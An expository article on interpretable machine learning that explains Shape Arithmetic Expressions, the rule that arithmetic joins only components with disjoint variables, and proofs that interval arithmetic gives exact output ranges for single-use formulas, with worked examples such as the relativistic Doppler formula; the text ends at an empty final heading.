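# Disjoint variables and interval arithmetic as rules for keeping a model readable

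## Expressions, intervals and what it means for a model to be readable

Interpretable machine learning deals with models whose workings a person can follow. Many of these models combine small parts, each simple enough to understand on its own, into a prediction. Depending on how the parts are combined, a person may understand every part but not the whole model. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, proposed two rules for combining parts so that the whole model stays readable. The stricter rule allows arithmetic only between parts that share no input variables.

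When parts of a model share an input, knowing the range of each part may not be enough to find the range of the output. Suppose a model has three inputs, x, y and z, each between 0 and 1. One part computes f = x + y, which ranges from 0 to 2, and another computes g = x − z, which ranges from −1 to 1. The model's output is f − g. Someone who knows only the two ranges would calculate a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 2 − (−1) = 3. But (x + y) − (x − z) simplifies to y + z, which ranges only from 0 to 2. The estimated range is twice as wide as the true one and includes negative outputs that the model can never produce. The error arises because x occurs in both parts, as a later section explains in full.

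### Formulas, functions and ranges

The example relies on the difference between an expression, which is a written formula, and a function, which assigns an output to each input, however it is written. For instance, (x + y) − (x − z) and y + z are two expressions for the same function. In *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis*, the computer scientists van Emden and Moa criticised earlier work for conflating expressions with functions. They point out that variables occur only in expressions, where they can recur any number of times. "x appears twice" therefore describes a formula, and another formula for the same function may contain x only once or not at all.

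Under their definition, a variable is an expression, and so is the result of applying an operation to one expression, such as a square root, or to two, such as +. Drawing these steps produces an expression tree, with variables and constants at the leaves and operations at the inner nodes. The tree for (x + y) − (x − z) has the middle minus sign at the top, a plus and a minus below it, and x, y, x and z as leaves. It has seven nodes, while the tree for y + z has three.

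A component is a part of a model that computes a value from some of the input variables. In an expression tree, it is a node together with everything below it. Two components have disjoint variables when no input variable occurs in both. For example, x + y and z² have disjoint variables, but x + y and x − z do not, because both contain x.

A box is a set of inputs in which each variable ranges over its own interval, independently of the others. In the example, the box contains every combination of x, y and z between 0 and 1. Real data rarely fill a box. For instance, a box that covers ages from 20 to 65 and work experience from 0 to 45 years includes a 20-year-old with 45 years of experience. The image of a function is the set of all values it takes on a given box. In the example, the image is every value from 0 to 2, written [0, 2]. An enclosure is an interval that contains the image and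 may be wider, such as [−1, 3].

The interval [−1, 3] comes from interval arithmetic, which replaces the usual operations on numbers with operations on intervals. Its rule for subtraction is [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. Van Emden and Moa prove that evaluating an expression with interval arithmetic always yields an enclosure, which contains every value the function takes and possibly others. They add that the enclosure is typically considerably wider than the image. How much wider depends on the expression. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for y + z and [−1, 3] for the longer formula, although both define the same function and so have the same image.

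### Symbolic regression and additive models

Symbolic regression is one of two families of models with a particular reputation for being readable. In it, a computer searches for a formula that fits the data. Ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a fixed form, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also looks for the form. The result is a closed-form expression, which combines variables, constants and arithmetic with well-known functions such as sines and exponentials. Aldeia explains in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) that many of the algorithms use genetic programming. They keep a population of candidate formulas, recombine and alter them, and retain the better ones over many rounds. One of Aldeia's examples is a formula, derived from patients' health records, that predicts which cases of high blood pressure will resist treatment.

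People regard these models as readable because the whole model fits on a line. A reader can work out a prediction by hand, differentiate the formula or check what happens when an input becomes very large. This holds only while the formula stays short. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar used PySR, a symbolic regression program, to fit measurements of the stress in aluminium at 300 °C as it stretches. They scored the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average. The formula 63.3e^(−x) is easy to read, but its R² is 0.163. To reach 0.970, the program needed

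y = 168 cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x)))(x − 2.03)) − 88.1.

Few readers could say what that curve looks like without plotting it, even though the curves can be simple. For aluminium at room temperature, stress rises in a straight line, bends, peaks and then falls until the metal breaks.

The other family, generalized additive models (GAMs), relies on plots from the start. A GAM has the form

g(y) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

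Here, unlike in the opening example, y is the quantity to predict and x₁ to xₙ are the inputs. Each f is a shape function, a function of one variable that the model learns from data and people are meant to read from its plot. The link function g puts the prediction on a scale where adding the shape functions' outputs makes sense. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is often the logit, which converts a probability into a number without upper or lower limit.

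A GAM can be called readable because each shape function depends on a single input and the model only adds the results. As *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) explains, this makes the value of a shape function that input's contribution to the output. With a logit link, the contributions add up on the logit scale, so a reader who wants probabilities has to convert the total. The components of a GAM also have disjoint variables by construction. However, a GAM can be hard to read if its plots are messy. *BAM* (2026), which proposes a more constrained kind of additive model, notes that free-form shape functions can be difficult to interpret on their own.

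Using only addition also severely limits what a model can express. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar trained GAMs on data from known physics equations. For the distance between two points in a plane, the GAM reached an R² of only 0.229, against 0.989 for XGBoost, a standard model that people don't expect to be able to read. An extended version, the GA2M, adds terms in two variables, which people can view as heat maps. The GA2M reached 0.966 on the distance formula. Another equation, for the rate at which a charge radiates energy, multiplies and divides several variables. The GA2M reached 0.835 on it, against 0.988 for XGBoost.

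The extra pairwise terms in a GA2M make the model harder to read, partly because a heat map takes more effort than a curve. The terms can also share variables. If one term uses x₁ and x₂ and another uses x₁ and x₃, their variables are not disjoint, so a reader who wants to know what x₁ does has to study both terms together.

### Measuring readability by size

A long formula can be as opaque as any other model, so researchers in symbolic regression need a way to tell readable formulas from unreadable ones, and they mostly use size. They may count the nodes of the expression tree or the symbols in the formula, or they may measure the tree's depth, which is the number of nodes on the longest path from top to bottom. *GESR* (2026), which introduces a new search method, compares methods by their average number of nodes, on the grounds that overly complex expressions lose physical meaning and are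 harder for people to interpret. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) also uses the node count to assess interpretability.

Description length is a more elaborate measure from information theory. It adds the information needed to write down the formula to the information needed to record the errors that the formula leaves in the data:

L(D) = L(f) + L(D|f).

Here D is the dataset and f is the formula. A longer formula is worth having if it shortens the record of errors by more than its own extra length. Aldeia observes that this favours simple formulas when data are scarce and tolerates more complex ones as data accumulate. This is a sensible protection against overfitting, but description length is an odd measure of readability, because a formula does not become easier to read when someone collects more data.

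Size is easy to compute, and very long formulas are hard to read. Limiting size also helps the search. Finding the best formula is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case, but *How Hard Is Science?* proves that the problem becomes tractable once the depth or size of the tree has a fixed limit.

A small formula can be harder to understand than a larger one. *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression* (Kommenda, Beham and colleagues, 2015) compares e^(sin √x) with 7x² + 3x + 5. The first has a tree of four nodes and the second a tree of nine, yet most people would call the polynomial simpler. The paper proposes a score that depends on which operations a formula uses and how it nests them, with steep penalties for sines, exponentials and logarithms. The polynomial scores 17 and e^(sin √x) scores 65,536.

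Kacprzyk and van der Schaar were unconvinced. They found the scoring rules arbitrary and could not see under what assumptions one formula would be nearly 4,000 times as complex as the other. Both formulas have a single variable, so a reader can plot either one and see what it does. Their broader complaint applies to size measures as well: none of them starts from how a reader will actually analyse the model. (They have since proposed a measure that does, and a later section takes it up.)

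The formulas xy − z and xy − x, with x, y and z again ranging from 0 to 1, illustrate the complaint. Both trees have five nodes and a depth of three, and both contain one multiplication and one subtraction, so the formulas are equal by every measure described so far. For xy − z, a reader can take the range of xy, which is [0, 1], subtract the range of z, and get the exact range, [−1, 1]. The same steps also give [−1, 1] for xy − x, but this is too wide. The formula equals x(y − 1), which is never positive, and its image is [−1, 0].

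Whether a model is a closed-form expression is also a poor guide to its readability. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar point out that the term technically covers even some deep neural networks, such as fully connected ones with sigmoid units. Each unit computes a weighted sum t of its inputs and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which needs only arithmetic and an exponential. Substituting the units into one another gives a single very long formula. With two hidden layers of ten units each, every input variable occurs 100 times in it. A size limit would rightly reject this formula, but only for its length, and the repeated variables are a separate problem.

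### Two senses of readable

"Readable" can mean that a person can understand the model, or that a person or program can answer a stated question about it with little work. A model that is readable in one sense is often, but not always, readable in the other.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) give a formal definition of interpretability. For a given question about a model's decision, they call one class of models more interpretable than another if the question is computationally easier to answer for that class. Many of their results agree with common opinion. For example, finding the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision is easy for linear models and decision trees but NP-complete (among the hardest of a large class of problems) for neural networks.

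The ranking of linear models and decision trees, however, depends on the question. Finding the smallest set of input values that settles the decision, whatever the other inputs are, is easy for linear models but NP-complete for decision trees. When some inputs are fixed, counting the ways of filling in the rest that lead to acceptance is easy for decision trees but intractable for linear models. Barceló and colleagues do not present their definition as the right notion of interpretability, and they acknowledge that most other definitions refer to people.

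GAMs show how far apart the two senses can be. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied how to check whether a given set of inputs is enough to determine a GAM's yes-or-no decision. The natural method is to test the decision against the worst-case values of all the other inputs, which requires the minimum and maximum of each remaining shape function. A program can calculate these values directly for splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. If the shape functions are small neural networks or ensembles of decision trees and the inputs are continuous, the problem is intractable in the worst case, even though each shape function has only one input. A person could still read the highest and lowest points off the plots closely enough for most purposes, but an exact answer with a guarantee is hard to get.

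A model can also be hard to read even when its output is easy to bound. A program can bound the output of a GAM with 500 spline terms almost instantly by adding up the ranges of the terms, but nobody can keep 500 plots in mind.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar call a readable model "transparent" and use the word in both senses. They begin with the usual definition, that a model is transparent if a person understands how it functions. In their practical example of the rules, they use a narrower test, which is whether one can easily find the interval of values an expression takes, given an interval for each input. This test concerns the image of a function on a box, so one can prove mathematically when the answer follows from the parts, but finding out whether people understand the resulting models requires experiments with readers.

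## Two rules for building a readable model

The models that Kacprzyk and van der Schaar propose combine the arithmetic of symbolic regression with the plotted curves of a GAM. They call such a model a Shape Arithmetic Expression, or SHARE. It is a formula made of variables, numbers, the operations +, −, × and ÷, and shape functions, which a computer fits to the data. One of their examples is

s₁(x₄ s₂(x₂)) + x₁ / (s₃(x₃) − 2.3).

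A reader needs the formula and three plots, one for each shape function s. A shape function can also take a category as input, such as a type of material. It then assigns a number to each category, and its plot is a bar chart.

Every GAM is a SHARE. So is every closed-form expression, if one counts sines, exponentials and the like as shape functions. SHAREs can therefore be just as unreadable as a very long formula. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem of 1957 gives an extreme case. According to the theorem, any continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1, equals a sum of the form

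f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q g_q(Σ_p φ_{p,q}(x_p)),

where q runs from 0 to 2n, p runs from 1 to n, and every g and φ is a continuous function of one variable. In principle, then, SHAREs can approximate any continuous function. But each variable occurs 2n + 1 times in this sum. With three inputs, a reader would have 28 curves to study, and each input would affect all seven terms.

### The rules and the reasons for them

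Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's two rules narrow SHAREs down to the ones they call transparent.

The first rule is that, for any function s of one variable, s(x) is transparent for every input variable x, and s(f) is transparent whenever f is.

Under Rule 2, if f and g are transparent and have disjoint variables, then f + g, f − g, f × g and f ÷ g are also transparent.

A variable on its own is transparent too, because s can be the function that returns its input unchanged.

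The example above follows both rules. Rule 1 covers s₂(x₂). Since x₄ does not occur in it, Rule 2 covers the product x₄ s₂(x₂), and Rule 1 then covers s₁ of that product. In the other half, s₃(x₃) − 2.3 depends only on x₃, so Rule 1 covers it, and Rule 2 allows x₁ to be divided by it. One half uses x₂ and x₄ and the other uses x₁ and x₃, so Rule 2 also allows their sum. If the numerator were x₂ instead of x₁, each half would still be transparent, but their sum would break Rule 2.

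Kacprzyk and van der Schaar define a transparent model only as one that can be built by following these rules. This makes the rules correct by definition, but it doesn't show that people can understand or analyse the resulting models. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar claim only that the rules may be enough in certain scenarios. Kacprzyk's doctoral thesis, *Transparent machine learning for scientific modelling beyond closed-form equations* (2026), starts instead with a mathematical account of what makes some equations easy to analyse, and builds the models on that account.

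The argument for Rule 1 is that a person can plot s, a function of one variable, and describe it by where it rises and falls. Suppose the reader knows that f ranges from 0 to 2 and rises as x rises. They need only look at the plot of s between 0 and 2 to find the range of s(f). If s falls throughout that interval, s(f) falls as x rises. A function of one variable is also easier to edit if part of the model needs fixing.

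The argument for Rule 2 is that components with disjoint variables act independently. Whatever value f takes, g can still take any of its own values, so the reader can reuse what they learned about each component separately. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's example is the image: if a reader knows the images of f and g, interval arithmetic gives the image of their sum, difference, product or ratio. (The next section proves this.)

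### Simon's decomposable systems

Both rules rest on the assumption that people sometimes understand a complex expression by splitting it into smaller ones, understanding those, and then working out how they interact. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar base this on research into perception and problem solving, including work by the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described a complex system as one with many parts whose interactions make the properties of the whole hard to infer, even from the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction.

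Simon argued that many such systems are easier to understand because their parts interact only weakly. One example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and poorly insulated partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, almost independently of the other rooms, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures. Simon called systems like this nearly decomposable. In a fully decomposable system, such as a very thin gas, one can treat the parts as if they did not interact.

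According to Simon, this structure helps people understand a system because they can ignore the details inside one part while studying how it affects another. Without it, the analysis might require more memory and calculation than people can manage.

The output of a component is a single number, and the rest of the formula uses only that number. This is true of any expression tree, including one with shared variables. Under Rule 2, the outputs can also vary independently. In (x + y) − (x − z), from the previous section, the two components share x, so a high value of x raises both at once, and a reader who looks only at their ranges will miss this.

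Rule 2 is stricter than near-decomposability because it forbids even weak interactions between components. For example, the formula (x + y) − (0.001x + z) breaks the rule because its two components share x. Yet when all inputs are between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [−1.001, 2], which is close to the image, [−1, 1.999]. For most purposes, a reader could treat the components as independent. Simon's evidence about people also came from tasks other than reading formulas. When people draw a face, for example, they usually start with the outline, then add the features, then fill in the details of each one. This suggests that people organise knowledge in layers, but it does not show that they read formulas this way.

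### From the rules to transparent SHAREs

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar define a transparent SHARE as a SHARE that meets three conditions:

- Every arithmetic operation joins two components with disjoint variables.
- No shape function takes the output of another shape function as its input, which rules out s₁(s₂(x)).
- The formula contains no numeric constants.

The condition on arithmetic is Rule 2. The bans on nesting and constants are meant to remove duplicates, not to make the formula readable, since Rule 1 allows s₁(s₂(x)). If the shape functions are flexible enough, a single curve can do about the same as two nested ones, so there is no reason to draw two.

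Constants are redundant for a similar reason. Adding 3 to a component or multiplying it by 2 amounts to applying a straight-line function, which a shape function can do. (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar say this of any operation with a constant. That is not quite right, since 3 ÷ f is not a straight-line function of f, but it still depends on f alone, so a shape function can take its place wherever f is not zero.) If the definition allowed constants, the same model would have endless versions, because one can double the input to a curve and stretch the curve to compensate. In the opening example, one can remove the 2.3 by moving the curve s₃ down by that amount:

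s₁(x₄ s₂(x₂)) + x₁ / s₃(x₃).

Shape functions can absorb changes of units in the same way. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies it by one constant and adds another, which changes a curve but does not lengthen the formula.

A few duplicate formulas remain. For example, x + y equals log(eˣ × eʸ) for all real x and y, and both formulas are transparent SHAREs if one treats the logarithm and the exponentials as shape functions. A user would naturally choose the sum because it needs no shape functions, while the other formula needs three.

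The bans on nesting and constants make sense only when the computer can learn whatever curve is needed. Ordinary symbolic regression works from a fixed list of functions. If the list contains the sine and the exponential but no single function equal to e^(sin x), a ban on nesting rules out that formula. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar therefore suggest using only Rule 2 there.

A GAM meets all three conditions, since each of its terms uses a different variable. If the GAM has a link function, the inverse of that function is one more curve, applied to the total. This fits the common view that GAMs are readable. But a GA2M whose terms share a variable breaks Rule 2.

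### Why each variable can occur only once

A SHARE satisfies Rule 2 exactly when it is a single-use expression, meaning that each variable occurs at most once in its expression tree. Testing for this is quicker than checking the rule directly, which requires comparing the variables on both sides of every arithmetic operation.

To prove this, suppose that a variable x occurs at two leaves of the tree, A and B. Let C be their lowest common ancestor, the node where the paths up from A and B first meet. C cannot be a shape function, because a shape function has only one child, and the paths would already have met at or below that child. C is therefore an arithmetic operation with two children. A and B lie under different children, since otherwise the paths would again have met earlier. So x occurs on both sides of C, which breaks Rule 2.

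Conversely, if an arithmetic operation breaks Rule 2, some variable appears on both sides of the operation, and so at least twice in the tree.

In (x + y) − (x − z), only the middle minus sign breaks the rule, because the paths from the two x's meet there. The components x + y and x − z are both transparent.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar use this test in their genetic programming search program. When the program grows a random tree, it never uses a variable twice. When it replaces one branch of a formula with a branch from another, the new branch may contain only variables that were in the old branch or that the formula did not use. Every formula the program tries therefore satisfies Rule 2, and it never has to generate and discard formulas that break it.

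Complexity theorists study similar expressions, usually with only addition and multiplication, under the name "read-once formulas". *Characterizing Arithmetic Read-Once Formulae* (2014) cites a result that also depends on the lowest common ancestor of two variables. If the variables meet at a multiplication, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, and if they meet at an addition, it does not. In (x + y)z, for example, x interacts with z but not with y. *PIT and Reconstruction for Sums of Powers* (2026) covers a variant in which each variable first goes through its own one-variable polynomial. This is close to a transparent SHARE, except that a SHARE can also have division and can apply curves higher up in the tree. The result about interactions no longer holds with these higher curves. In (x + y)², the variables meet at an addition, but expanding the square gives the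 term 2xy. To tell whether two inputs of a SHARE interact, a reader must also look at the curves above the point where they meet.

### How large a transparent SHARE can get

The three conditions also limit the size of the formula. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar prove the limits by induction, but one can also derive them by counting.

Suppose a model uses d of its n available inputs. With no constants and no repeated variables, its tree has exactly d leaves. As the tree is built up from these leaves, each arithmetic operation joins two pieces into one, while a shape function leaves the number of pieces unchanged. Joining all d leaves into one tree therefore takes d − 1 arithmetic operations.

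The d leaves and d − 1 operations make 2d − 1 nodes. Because shape functions cannot be nested, at most one can sit directly above each of these nodes, so the tree has at most 2d − 1 shape functions and 4d − 2 nodes in total. A path from the top of the tree to a leaf contains at most d − 1 operations and one leaf. Each of these d nodes can have one shape function above it, so the path has at most 2d nodes. Since d is at most n, a transparent SHARE has at most 4n − 2 nodes and a depth of at most 2n.

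With three inputs, the limits are ten nodes and a depth of six. The following formula reaches both:

s₅(s₄(s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂)) × s₃(x₃)).

A GAM with n inputs has n variables, n shape functions and n − 1 additions, or 3n − 1 nodes, not counting a link function. For three inputs, that is eight. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar conclude that even the largest transparent SHAREs are not much longer than a GAM, although they can express far more complicated interactions. The number of curves grows faster than the number of nodes, however:

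| Inputs | Nodes in a GAM | Nodes in the largest transparent SHARE | Curves in a GAM | Curves in the largest transparent SHARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 29 | 38 | 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 299 | 398 | 100 | 199 |

With many inputs, the largest SHARE has about a third more nodes than a GAM but almost twice as many curves, and readers probably spend most of their time on the curves. Some of SHARE's curves are also harder to interpret. Each curve in a GAM is plotted against an input, such as age, but s₄ in the formula above is plotted against the sum of two other curves, and that sum may have no familiar meaning.

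### Rewriting the Doppler formula

A formula that breaks Rule 2 may have an equivalent that satisfies it. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar give the example of the relativistic Doppler formula, which relates the frequency ω that an observer measures to the frequency ω₀ that a light source emits:

ω = (1 + v/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) × ω₀.

Here v is the speed at which the observer and the source approach each other and c is the speed of light. The dataset that the example comes from treats c as a variable. Both v and c occur twice, once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it is hard to see at a glance what happens to ω when v changes. But they occur only in the combination v/c. The formula therefore becomes

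ω = s₁(v/c) × ω₀, with s₁(x) = (1 + x)/√(1 − x²).

Now each variable occurs once, and a reader can study s₁ as a curve. It is defined between −1 and 1, increases throughout, and grows without limit as x approaches 1. Since s₁(0) = 1, the frequency does not change when v is zero. It doubles at 60% of the speed of light and triples at 80%. The new formula also makes it obvious that ω is proportional to ω₀ and otherwise depends only on the ratio of v to c.

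This only moves the complicated part of the formula into s₁. Rule 1 allows any function of one variable, so one can always hide repetition of a single quantity this way. The long cosine formula for aluminium in the previous section contains x twice, but plotted as a curve it is just s(x), a transparent SHARE with two nodes. This is reasonable for aluminium because the curve is easier to understand than the formula, but the rule would also allow a jagged, unreadable curve.

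Kacprzyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that the assumption behind Rule 1, that anyone can understand a one-variable function by plotting it, is sometimes too strong. In their program, each shape function is a small neural network with five hidden layers of ten units. It has roughly 470 adjustable numbers but counts as one node toward the size limits. To keep the curves smooth, they penalise large weights, stop training early and use a smooth activation function. They also suggest using splines with few pieces to control how complicated a curve can get.

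Even a smooth curve can be hard to read accurately from a plot. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar write that s₁ switches from bending downwards to bending upwards at x = 0, but its second derivative, s₁(x)(1 + 2x)/(1 − x²)², changes sign at x = −1/2. The error is harmless here, but this kind of detail is easy to get from a formula.

The curve also obscures the distinction between two physical effects that the original formula keeps apart, so a physicist might prefer the formula. For an observer moving towards the source, the factor 1 + v/c is the ordinary Doppler effect, which also occurs with sound waves, and the square root comes from the slowing of moving clocks.

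In this case, it is possible to remove the repetition without a learned or plotted curve. The function s₁(x) simplifies to √((1 + x)/(1 − x)), and (1 + x)/(1 − x) equals 2/(1 − x) − 1. This gives

ω = ω₀ √(2/(1 − v/c) − 1).

Each variable occurs once, and the reader can follow the effect of v step by step. As v rises, 1 − v/c falls, which raises the fraction and therefore ω. The original formula was harder to read only because of how it was written. Simon argued more generally that how complex a structure is depends critically on how we describe it.

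This rewriting works because v and c always appear as the same ratio, but not every formula can be rewritten this way. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar count 86 of 100 well-known physics equations as fitting their rules. A later section covers that figure and the functions that can't be written using each variable only once.

### Models with many variables

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar also argue that their notion of transparency scales well as the number of variables grows. People can think about only a few things at once, so a reader cannot take in a large formula whole. If the model follows the rules, they can start with the smallest components and, at each step, use what they know about two of them to understand a larger one. Given enough time, they can work up the tree until they understand the whole formula.

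An arithmetic formula with d variables has at least 2d − 1 nodes, so a fixed limit of 20 nodes rules out every formula with more than ten variables, however simple its structure. According to Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, anyone who judges readability by size must either give up on problems with many variables or accept very large formulas as readable.

The argument is strongest when the reader can summarise each component briefly. To find the range of the output, they need to remember only each component's minimum and maximum. A model with 100 inputs takes 99 joins and up to 199 readings from plots, which is tedious but possible with pencil and paper. The argument is less convincing if understanding means picturing the whole model, because the effect of one input may depend on many others. In x₁x₂, for instance, raising x₁ by one changes the product by x₂, and each further operation or curve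 above the product can alter that effect again.

Models with more parts also still take more work to understand. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar accept that some transparent SHAREs take longer to understand than others and that extra constraints may be necessary in practice. To help users choose, they list the most accurate model they find for each number of shape functions. That number is a measure of size, so their method still relies on size to compare models that all satisfy the rules.

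## Why interval arithmetic is exact when no variable is shared

A reader is doing interval arithmetic when they work up a formula one component at a time and note only each component's minimum and maximum. If no two components share a variable, the interval they reach at the top of the tree is exactly the image of the model. Ramon Moore proved this in 1966 for formulas that use only the four arithmetic operations. The proof extends easily to formulas that also contain curves, so it covers the models that satisfy Rules 1 and 2, under conditions given after the proof.

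### Operations on intervals

Moore defined each operation on intervals by means of the same operation on numbers. As van Emden (2011), in *From Interval Arithmetic to Interval Constraints*, quotes the definition, X ∘ Y is the set of all values x ∘ y with x from X and y from Y, where ∘ stands for +, −, × or ÷. Nobody can try every pair of numbers, so in practice people calculate only the endpoints. Kearfott (2016), in *Interval Arithmetic*, gives formulas equivalent to these:

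[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

[a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain zero.

A sum is largest when both numbers are as large as possible. A difference is largest when the first number is large and the second is small, which is why d appears in the lower endpoint and c in the upper one. If y is fixed, the product xy changes at a constant rate as x moves from a to b, so it is largest at one end and smallest at the other. The same is true of y, so the extreme products occur when both numbers are endpoints. Which endpoints give the extremes depends on the signs, so the formula includes all four combinations. For [2, 3] × [−1, 2], the four products are −2, 4, −3 and 6, so the result is [−3, 6]. Dividing by y means multiplying by 1/y, which falls as y rises, provided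 y stays on one side of zero.

These formulas give the smallest and largest results, and every value in between is also a possible result. Hickey, Ju and van Emden prove in *Interval Arithmetic* that if two numbers each range over a closed and bounded interval, the values of a continuous function of them also form a closed and bounded interval. The pairs (x, y) form a rectangle, so a straight line within it connects the pair with the smallest result to the pair with the largest. The result changes continuously along that line, so it takes every value in between.

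The same reasoning covers a continuous function s of one variable. Its image on [a, b] runs from its lowest value there to its highest. If s rises throughout, the image is [s(a), s(b)], and if s falls throughout, it is [s(b), s(a)]. Otherwise, finding the image means comparing s(a) and s(b) with the value of s at every peak and trough between a and b. For example, the square function equals 1 and 4 at the ends of [−1, 2], but it falls to 0 between them, so its image is [0, 4].

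### The enclosure guarantee

We apply interval arithmetic to a whole formula by placing each variable's interval at its leaf in the expression tree and working upwards. As noted in the first section, the interval at the top contains the formula's image whether or not variables repeat.

The proof starts with any input in the box. At the leaves, each number lies in its interval. If the two numbers that go into an operation lie in their intervals, the result lies in the operation's interval, because that interval contains the result for every possible pair. The same holds for a curve. Repeating the argument at each node up to the top shows that the output lies in the final interval.

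The idea is older than Moore's work. According to *Interval analysis theory and applications* (2000), a text first published in Russian in 1951 already stated the rules for intervals of positive numbers and used them to bound the values of formulas. Moore was the first to prove the general guarantee, according to Hickey and colleagues. Two later writers independently called it the fundamental theorem of interval arithmetic.

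An enclosure is an interval that contains every output a model can produce, but it may also contain values that no input produces. If the enclosure for a recommended dose stays under the safe limit, the model never recommends an unsafe dose. If it goes over the limit, someone checking the model can't tell whether the model is unsafe or the interval is too wide.

### The exactness theorem

The exactness theorem applies to formulas built from variables, constants, continuous functions of one variable and the four arithmetic operations. If each variable occurs at most once in the formula, interval arithmetic gives its exact image on any box where no divisor's interval contains zero.

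The proof is by induction, from the leaves of the tree up. It shows that the interval is exact at the leaves, and that it is exact at any node if it is exact for the components directly below.

At a leaf, the image of a variable is its own interval, and the image of a constant c is [c, c].

If the interval F is exactly the image of a component f, then applying a curve s to f gives exactly the values that s takes on F. The minimum and maximum of those values give the image of s(f) exactly.

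Finally, for an arithmetic operation f ∘ g, we assume that the intervals F and G are exactly the images of f and g. The enclosure guarantee shows that F ∘ G contains every value of f ∘ g, so we only need to show that it contains no other values.

Any number w in F ∘ G equals u ∘ v for some u in F and some v in G. Since F and G are the images of f and g, some setting of f's variables makes f equal to u, and some setting of g's variables makes g equal to v. Because f and g share no variable, the two settings cannot conflict, and because the inputs fill a box, the box contains the input that combines them. At that input, the formula's value is u ∘ v = w. Every number in F ∘ G is therefore a value that the component takes, which completes the proof.

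If we plot f on one axis and g on the other, the intervals F and G form the sides of a rectangle. When f and g share no variables, the pair (f, g) reaches every point of the rectangle, and the interval formulas give the range of the operation over exactly that rectangle.

When the components share a variable, some points in the rectangle may be unreachable. In the example from the first section, (x + y) − (x − z) with all inputs between 0 and 1, the false maximum of 3 comes from the point where the first component is 2 and the second is −1. No input reaches that point, because the first component equals 2 only if x = 1 and the second equals −1 only if x = 0.

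### How variables reach the components

Van Emden and Moa give a version of this proof that tracks how variables are copied. They define a distribution function, δ, which turns the list of inputs to the whole formula into two lists, one for each component. Evaluating f ∘ g then means applying δ, evaluating f and g on their own lists, and combining the two results.

One of their examples is x·y + y·z. Here δ turns the list (x, y, z) into (x, y) and (y, z), so it copies y. Both components compute the same function, multiplication, but their sum is not twice that function. The result also depends on which of their inputs are copies of each other, and δ records this.

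If the components have disjoint variables, δ only cuts the list in two. Any pair of shorter lists therefore comes from some input to the whole formula, and the proof uses this fact when it combines the two settings. If δ copies y, many pairs come from no input. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (1, 1) would require y to be 0 in the first component and 1 in the second. In interval arithmetic, δ copies the interval of y instead of a single value, so each component ranges over its copy separately.

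Interval arithmetic can also be exact when a variable is shared. Kearfott notes that the converse of the theorem is false, and x·y + y·z is a counterexample. If all three variables are between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2]. This is exact, since the formula equals 0 when all the variables are 0 and 2 when they are all 1. Sharing y does not widen the result because both products are smallest at y = 0 and largest at y = 1.

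*Single Use Expressions, Optimizing Compilers, and Rounding* gives an example of the same formula on another box, where the shared variable y is between −1 and 1, x is between 1 and 2, and z is between −2 and −1. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4], but the image is only [−1, 1]. A formula with a repeated variable therefore has to be checked on each box, while interval arithmetic is exact for a single-use expression on every box that meets the conditions.

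### A worked example

Consider the formula (x₁ + 2)·x₂ − x₃², with x₁ in [0, 1], and x₂ and x₃ both in [−1, 2]. Each variable occurs once, if one treats the square as a curve instead of writing it as x₃·x₃, which would repeat the variable. The calculation goes as follows:

| Component | Interval | Where it is lowest | Where it is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 2 | [2, 3] | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
| (x₁ + 2)·x₂ | [−3, 6] | x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 |
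| x₃² | [0, 4] | x₃ = 0 | x₃ = 2 |
| (x₁ + 2)·x₂ − x₃² | [−7, 6] | x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, x₃ = 2 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, x₃ = 0 |

The last step is [−3, 6] − [0, 4] = [−3 − 4, 6 − 0] = [−7, 6]. Substituting the inputs in the bottom row gives both ends: 3 × (−1) − 4 = −7 and 3 × 2 − 0 = 6.

x₂ and x₃ have the same interval but are different variables, so one can be −1 while the other is 2. The product is lowest when x₁ + 2 is highest, because multiplying a negative number by 3 gives a lower result than multiplying it by 2. Always combining minimum with minimum would give −2 here instead of −3.

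The proof also shows how to find an input that produces any chosen output in the interval. For instance, the output is 0 if both sides of the subtraction are 1. The right side is 1 if x₃ = 1. The left side is 1 if x₁ + 2 = 2 and x₂ = 0.5. So the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.5, x₃ = 1 gives 0. At each operation, the reader only needs to choose two values that combine to the right result, and can then work on each side separately.

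### Reading the range of a learned model

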